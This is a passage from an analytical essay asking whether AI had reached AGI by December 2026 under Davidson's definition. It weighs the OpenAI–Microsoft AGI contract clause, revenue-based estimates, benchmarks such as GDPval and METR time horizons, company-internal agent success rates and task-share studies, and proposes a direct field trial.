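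Even the narrow milestone is hard to date. The group's original method used METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete, to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Lifland and colleagues now say this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. If the required horizon is a working year rather than a working month, it takes about three and a half more doublings to reach. People also disagree about whether the horizon will grow exponentially or faster as effective compute rises, and the two assumptions can lead to very different dates.

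In August 2026 the group added two methods. One is based on AI companies' revenue, and the other, which the group prefers, is based on how much AI speeds up those companies' software engineers. The second method tracks the speed-up minus one, so AI that makes no difference scores zero. Suppose engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months. They would work three times as fast after a year and nine times as fast after two. The forecast date is when this trend reaches the speed-up expected of an Automated Coder. The new methods made the group's timelines slightly shorter and, in its members' view, somewhat more reliable.

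The speed-up seems better to use than the length of a test task because it is closer to the event being forecast. But someone still has to decide how large a speed-up an Automated Coder would give. Even with a narrower milestone, which reduces disagreement about which tasks count, people can still disagree about how to tell when AI can do them.

### When a contract depended on the definition

OpenAI and Microsoft had to decide what AGI meant because money depended on it. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from there. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", which would be hard for a court to measure, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached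 AGI.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profit owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) instead gives the wording of OpenAI's charter as the clause's definition of AGI. Both accounts could be accurate if the charter defined AGI and the profit figure was used to test whether OpenAI had reached it.

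The profit test is precise, but it doesn't measure ability. Davidson estimates that AI that did 1% of the world's cognitive work would produce about $500 billion of value a year. If OpenAI could keep a tenth of that as profit, it would earn $100 billion in two years, with AI far short of even the 20% mark. But if several companies had AI that could do everything, price competition might keep any of them from ever earning that much.

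In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The check was necessary because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration. Verification would have ended its revenue payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless that access had already expired in 2030. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how the panel would choose its members or what test it would apply.

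| Period | Who decided | Test | What AGI would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board | the charter; from 2023, reportedly about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | not published | end of revenue payments, exclusivity and access to research methods |
| From April 2026 | nobody | none | nothing |

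In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said the contractual definition of AGI and the related process were unchanged. Two months later they dropped the AGI clause. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, its payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) notes that no panel remains and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce whether it has reached AGI.

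Governments that write AGI into law would face the same difficulty and have less room to renegotiate. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that writing a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". Instead of AGI, a law could name particular abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge whether Astra qualified. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Days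 earlier, Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (*GPT-6 Astra*, Hindustan Times).

Brockman's remark is poor evidence that AI had met either the charter's definition or Davidson's. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* adds that those materials left out the company's own test of economically valuable tasks, the published measure closest to the charter's definition. Under the October 2025 agreement, the same belief could have led to a formal declaration, a review by experts and the end of Microsoft's exclusive rights. By September 2026, Brockman, OpenAI's president, could state it at a press briefing without having to prove it.

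## What measurements say about the share of tasks AI can readily perform

Nobody has measured the share of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform, so Brockman would have struggled to prove his claim by Davidson's definition. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson acknowledged that his quantities were mostly "not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today". As a proxy, he used the size of the AI market in 2023, which was between 0.02% and 0.2% of the world's pay and suggested that the share was under 1%.

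### What AI revenue implies now

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $30 billion a year, or 0.06% of all pay worldwide. Even if their revenue grew tenfold in 2026, it would be only 0.6%. Other companies sell AI too, but by Davidson's reasoning, the share would still be around 1% at most.

The calculation assumes that AI costs as much as the people it replaces. The insurer in the worked case paid only a fifth as much, and a formula that allows for the difference is

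share of tasks = revenue ÷ (AI's price as a fraction of the wage × $50 trillion)

| Yearly AI revenue | AI costs as much as the wage | AI costs a fifth of the wage | AI costs a twentieth of the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 0.06% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| $300 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 12% |
| $1 trillion | 2% | 10% | 40% |

Nobody knows the average price for the whole economy, and competition can change it quickly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at about 5% of the cost per task. If every customer switched to the cheaper model, revenue from that work would fall by about 95%, even though AI could do slightly more of it.

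Revenue can also make the share look too high. Some people pay to use chatbots for homework help or company, which replaces no paid work. Customers also pay for failed attempts. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day, at list prices, in October 2026. That comes to $576,000 over 240 working days, yet people are still central to the research.

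Revenue is therefore consistent with a share of tasks anywhere from a fraction of 1% to more than 10%. It also measures use, whereas the definition concerns ability, so tests of what AI can do should be more informative.

### Comparing AI's work with a professional's

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (2025) comes closest to testing whether AI can perform tasks "as well as a human professional". Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or making an engineering drawing. Other professionals compared an AI's version with a human's without knowing which was which. In the first results, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's in just under half of the comparisons.

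That result, a score near 50%, suggests that AI matched professionals on average, because two equally good accountants would each win about half of their comparisons with each other. But an AI that was excellent at half the tasks and useless at the rest would get the same score, so the result doesn't show what share of the tasks AI could do. Calculating Davidson's percentage would require the result for each task separately.

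IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI now uses an internal successor to GDPval, called GDPval v2, with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra and wrote 22% fewer tokens. This shows progress between OpenAI's models, but not how either model compares with a professional.

GDPval also supplies a complete brief and all the necessary files, whereas much of the work in an ordinary job is finding out what somebody wants. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, is harder because it uses whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural designs and animated videos. The best agent produced work that a client would accept on 2.5% of these projects. The first GDPval results came out within weeks of this one, so the choice of tasks changed the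 score almost 20-fold. Both results predate the models of 2026, so they don't show what AI can do now.

Reliability matters as much as average quality, and some newer benchmarks measure it. In one, models answer questions using real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts independent, its accuracy on a single attempt would be 91% (0.91<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.625). An employer who saw only the 91% figure might not realise that the model got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once.

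On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, the best score in November 2026 was 53.9%, by Gemini 4 Carbon. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* also lists Fable 5.2 at 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 41.4%.

Averages like these depend on which tasks a benchmark includes. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This is sensible for comparing the newest models, but an estimate of the share of all cognitive work AI can do has to include the omitted fields, because people earn a lot of money in them. They omit these fields because they argue that many tasks are already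 not worth the price of Fable 5.2. If so, AI would fail the profit condition of the "readily" test on those tasks unless a cheaper model can do them.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It pays skilled programmers to do each task, has AI agents attempt it, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and reported the 27 hours mentioned earlier for the best public models.

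A success rate of 50% is far below what most employers expect of a professional. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, makes this objection to an earlier result, a horizon of about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. At 80% success, the same model's horizon was about four hours. A simple curve that fits both figures is

odds of success = 16 hours ÷ length of the task

| Success rate required | Longest task |
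|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the calculation shows how a model can have a horizon of two working days and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised with an hour's work.

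The shape of the curve is uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the range of error can also be very wide. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR has since added longer tasks.

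Time horizons do not convert into a share of the economy's tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that even a horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The people whose completion times were used to measure task length were new to each project, and an experienced employee might finish much sooner. The tasks also have clearer instructions than ordinary work, and answers that a computer can check.

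Kinniment and colleagues' update therefore included work that needs more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The models are improving at work that is hard to score, but those with a 27-hour time horizon in programming had little success on these cognitive tasks, which people are paid to do.

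### Results inside companies

The most detailed figures on AI in a real workplace come from OpenAI, which estimates how often its agents complete researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also gives some of the rates for particular kinds of work.

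| Kind of work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs trained models for users | 25% |

Few organisations are better placed than OpenAI to fit AI into their work, since it has the engineers, the computing power and a strong incentive to do so. These results are therefore closer than any benchmark to a test of what AI can "readily" do. Success varies from 25% to 79% within one occupation at this one company, so a single average for the whole economy would hide a lot of variation.

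A success rate below 100% can still be profitable. If an agent attempts a task first and a person does it again whenever the agent fails, then

hours saved = (success rate × hours the task takes a person) − hours spent instructing and checking

Giving an AI agent a three-hour task that it completes 46% of the time saves time on average if instructing it and checking its work take less than 1.4 hours. For a six-hour task with a success rate of 35%, the limit is 2.1 hours. So an agent may be more useful on the longer task, even though it fails more often. But these limits are easy to exceed. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

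Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same kind of data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an allowance for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on benchmarks were about six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

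Part of this difference comes from how the two sources measure time. Naam notes that an expert on a project might be up to ten times faster than the programmers who set METR's times. If so, the remaining gap is only a factor of three or four. Even that gap would make METR's horizons a poor guide to how much of a working day AI can take over, so Naam is right to give more weight to data from real work. However, both companies' figures concern AI research and don't directly measure what AI can do in accounting or teaching.

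A controlled field experiment randomly assigns some tasks to be done with AI and others without it, so the results don't depend on people's impressions. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer holds, but the programmers' mistaken impressions are still a reason to distrust surveys.

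METR found a similar problem at Anthropic, whose data and staff it studied from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls, employees estimated the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

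This effect is important, but it does not measure the share of tasks that AI can perform. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant. A tool that makes every researcher twice as fast doubles their output without taking over any jobs, and the effect on progress also depends on computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

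### What people use AI for

*Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026), a George Washington University working paper, cites data on the tasks people already give to AI, from a study of millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%.

That 33% could understate or overstate the share of tasks AI can readily perform. It could be too low because it leaves out people who use other companies' models, and because firms may not have tried AI on tasks it could do. It could be too high because a conversation about a task counts even if the person did most of the work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite another study in which 57% of AI use was classified as helping people with their work, not automating it.

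Employment is an even less direct measure. In the Claude study, the occupations where people used AI most were also those the US government expected to grow more slowly or shrink. Theoretical ability alone did not predict this pattern. But these were projections, not actual job losses. Employment in an occupation can also rise after AI takes over some of its tasks, if the work becomes cheaper and customers buy much more of it.

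### An attempt at a total

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's work comes closest to estimating the share of tasks AI can readily perform across the whole economy. They divided the tasks in the O*NET database into 23,850 smaller pieces across 923 US occupations and had three language models rate each piece from 0 to 4 on three scales.

| Scale | Lowest level (0) | Middle level (2) | Highest level (4) |
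|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | what to do is obvious | a manual helps, but the worker must use judgement | the worker creates new methods for others |
| Deployment difficulty | entirely digital | handling objects in a controlled setting | moving, sensing and handling objects in real time |
| Regulation | no barrier | professional standards restrict AI | a human must take moral responsibility |

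Dividing tasks into smaller pieces suits Davidson's definition well. O*NET treats "diagnose and repair heating systems" as one task, but Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga rate the diagnosis as digital work that takes judgement and the repair as simple work in an unpredictable physical setting. Their ratings are close to Davidson's treatment of a plumber, except that their taxonomy counts the second-by-second choice of movements as part of the physical difficulty.

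One study found that 40.2% of US labour time, weighted by economic value, goes to work that is entirely digital, faces no professional or legal barrier, and requires no more than the middle level of cognitive complexity, which the study treats as within AI's current reach. Professional standards block another 11.5%, legislation 8.0% and moral responsibility 0.1%, for a total of 19.6%.

To turn 40.2% into a figure like Davidson's, one has to decide how to treat these rules, which he would not have counted against AI's ability. One also has to allow for Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's standard, which was whether AI could at least halve the time a worker spends on a task. People may still do up to half the work on tasks that meet it. Their total also includes physical work. The table shows how each choice changes the figure, again assuming that cognitive work accounts for 73% of US pay.

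| What counts | Share of all US work | Share of US cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| All the work within AI's reach, as published | 40.2% | 55% |
| Only the time saved, if AI halves it | 20.1% | 28% |
| All the work within reach, plus the work that rules block | 59.8% | 82% |

All three results are above the 20% at which Davidson's takeoff begins, but they don't show that takeoff has begun, because none of them measures what AI can readily perform. The language models rated descriptions of tasks, and nobody had an AI do the work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga did not estimate how long a firm would need to connect AI to its records, what that would cost, or how much checking the results would need. An earlier study they cite found that even free AI would automate only 49% of tasks, because so many workplaces would each have to adapt it.

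The estimate of AI's cognitive abilities may also be too low. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga excluded work that only a specialist can do, although they noted in March 2026 that AI was already producing specialist-level results in research mathematics. Including such work would increase the total. They can rerun the whole classification for under $100, so the method could at least track changes from year to year.

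### What still falls short

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, asked experts what prevents current systems from automating most cognitive labour. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* lists weaknesses in work that is hard to check, long tasks, messy surroundings, reliability, learning on the job and original insight.

Parts of this list are out of date. AISI projected that AI would complete month-long tasks by 2030, based on an older METR trend in which time horizons doubled every seven months. At the current pace, a 27-hour horizon would grow to a working month, or about 167 hours, in less than ten months, during 2027. The experts also mostly agreed that AI failed to produce original insights of scientific value. That is no longer true in mathematics, because OpenAI's agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

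AI's weakness at work that is hard to check looks more persistent. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a computer can check a proof or run a program. It is much harder for a business strategy whose results take years to appear and may have other causes. Epoch AI found that recent accelerations in AI progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that they might not extend to work that computers can't check. Much of the world's pay goes to managers, teachers, salespeople and others whose work can't be checked this way.

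AISI's example of messy surroundings was an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine, and Claude failed to make a profit. Newer models do better at the early stages of such work. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model compared 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sellers about planned parks and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. The model did a lot of competent work from one request, but this didn't test whether it could find customers who would pay $20,000 a year.

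Epoch AI tested the newest models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its AI capabilities index. Epoch AI is a small research group, so the result covers only a narrow range of jobs. But its work is almost all cognitive and remote, and its staff know AI well, so Epoch AI ought to be one of the easier places for AI to succeed.

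### Whether AGI arrived in 2026

Brockman's remark at the launch of GPT-6 Astra was the most prominent claim that AGI had arrived, but he did not support it with a test. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported the remark as "Greg says AGI is here". After using more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks, its reviewers made the narrower claim that GPT-6 Astra was one of a new class of models that are fully capable AI engineers.

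Even if this judgement is right and AI can do all of an engineer's work, software accounts for only about 2% of American GDP, according to the figure Jones and Tonetti use. The judgement is about how well AI does one kind of work, but AGI must also be able to do nearly all other kinds of cognitive work.

Mollick came closer to a general claim. He defined AGI as an AI that matches the majority of human experts on most of the intellectual work people can do on a computer, and he called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition is easier to satisfy than Davidson's because it requires "most" tasks rather than nearly all, and because it leaves out dealing with other people, which he acknowledges is a large part of most jobs. Davidson's definition includes negotiating and teaching, since people can do both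 by video. The researchers in the Cybernews poll who thought AGI already existed were also answering a question about "a wide range" of tasks rather than nearly all.

Marcus denies that results like METR's show general intelligence. He argues that a 50% success rate is not reliable work and that the results cover only software. Davidson's definition also requires reliable performance across a wide range of tasks. Marcus's article dates from May 2026 and concerns Mythos Preview, so the size of the shortfall he describes is out of date, but newer horizon measurements use the same 50% standard and mostly the same kind of work.

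According to MindStudio, the ARC Prize team, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, called GPT-6 Astra's result a real step forward in interactive reasoning but warned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence. The warning is clearly right under Davidson's definition, because people are not paid to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The score matters only as a sign that AI could learn new tasks at work.

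By Davidson's definition, AI had not reached AGI by December 2026. Finding enough well-paid cognitive work that AI cannot yet readily do is sufficient to show this, even if the exact share is unknown. OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in OpenAI's own research, and the best models fall short of the standard for employees at Epoch AI. Both are remote, digital workplaces where people are keen to use AI. Since AI can't yet readily do nearly all the cognitive work there, it would be very surprising if it could in hospitals, schools and government offices.

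Whether AI has passed 20% is much less clear. The revenue figures are consistent with a share well below that, while the most cautious reading of Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's estimate is slightly above it. A share of more than 1% seems likely, given how much programming AI now does and how little it costs. Any more exact number would be mostly a guess about how much of AI's ability would remain after a year of integration in ordinary firms.

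### What a direct test would involve

Researchers could replace the guess with a trial. They would take a list of tasks from a database such as O*NET, estimate how much people earned from each in 2020, and draw a sample in which a task's chance of selection is proportional to that pay. The share of sampled tasks that AI passes would then estimate Davidson's percentage without further weighting. With 400 tasks and a true share of 20%, the estimate would usually be within four percentage points. A worldwide figure would need pay data from many countries, so a first trial would probably cover just one.

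For each task, a team of engineers would have a year to make AI work in a real firm. They could use any combination of systems, since the definition allows a collection. If the tasks cost an average of $120,000 each, as in the insurance example, 400 tasks would cost $48 million, which is little compared with what AI companies spend on training. The team would also need to record how much of the integration work AI did, because Davidson's definition leaves open whether that work should count.

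In the last months of the year, the firm would randomly assign cases to the AI or its usual staff. Professionals would judge the results without knowing who had produced them, as in GDPval. Where the law requires a person to make a decision, the AI could also make one that nobody acts on, and the judges could compare the two. The firm could test the AI on the thinking in physical jobs by having a worker wear a camera and follow its instructions. This would test whether the AI can diagnose a plumbing problem, for example, but not whether it can control movement from second to second.

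The researchers would have to count all the costs. METR has tried this on a small scale with its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test, in July 2026, that used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, which cost about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The expenditure horizons of the six AI models tested ranged from $0 to $3,300.

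METR counted the computing power for experiments as well as the price of running the AI, and it included failed ideas, which took up most of the human contributors' time. A trial of ordinary jobs should include all of these, plus the hours people spend on instructions, checking and correcting mistakes. It should also set in advance how many years a firm may take to recover its costs, since Davidson did not. A task would pass if the AI's work was as good as the staff's and the firm saved money overall.

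The main drawback of a year-long trial is that AI improves so quickly. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so a trial that used the same model throughout would be badly out of date when it finished. The team could reduce this problem by switching to the newest model for the final months. Most of the connections to the firm's records would still work, and the new model would retry any task the old one had failed.
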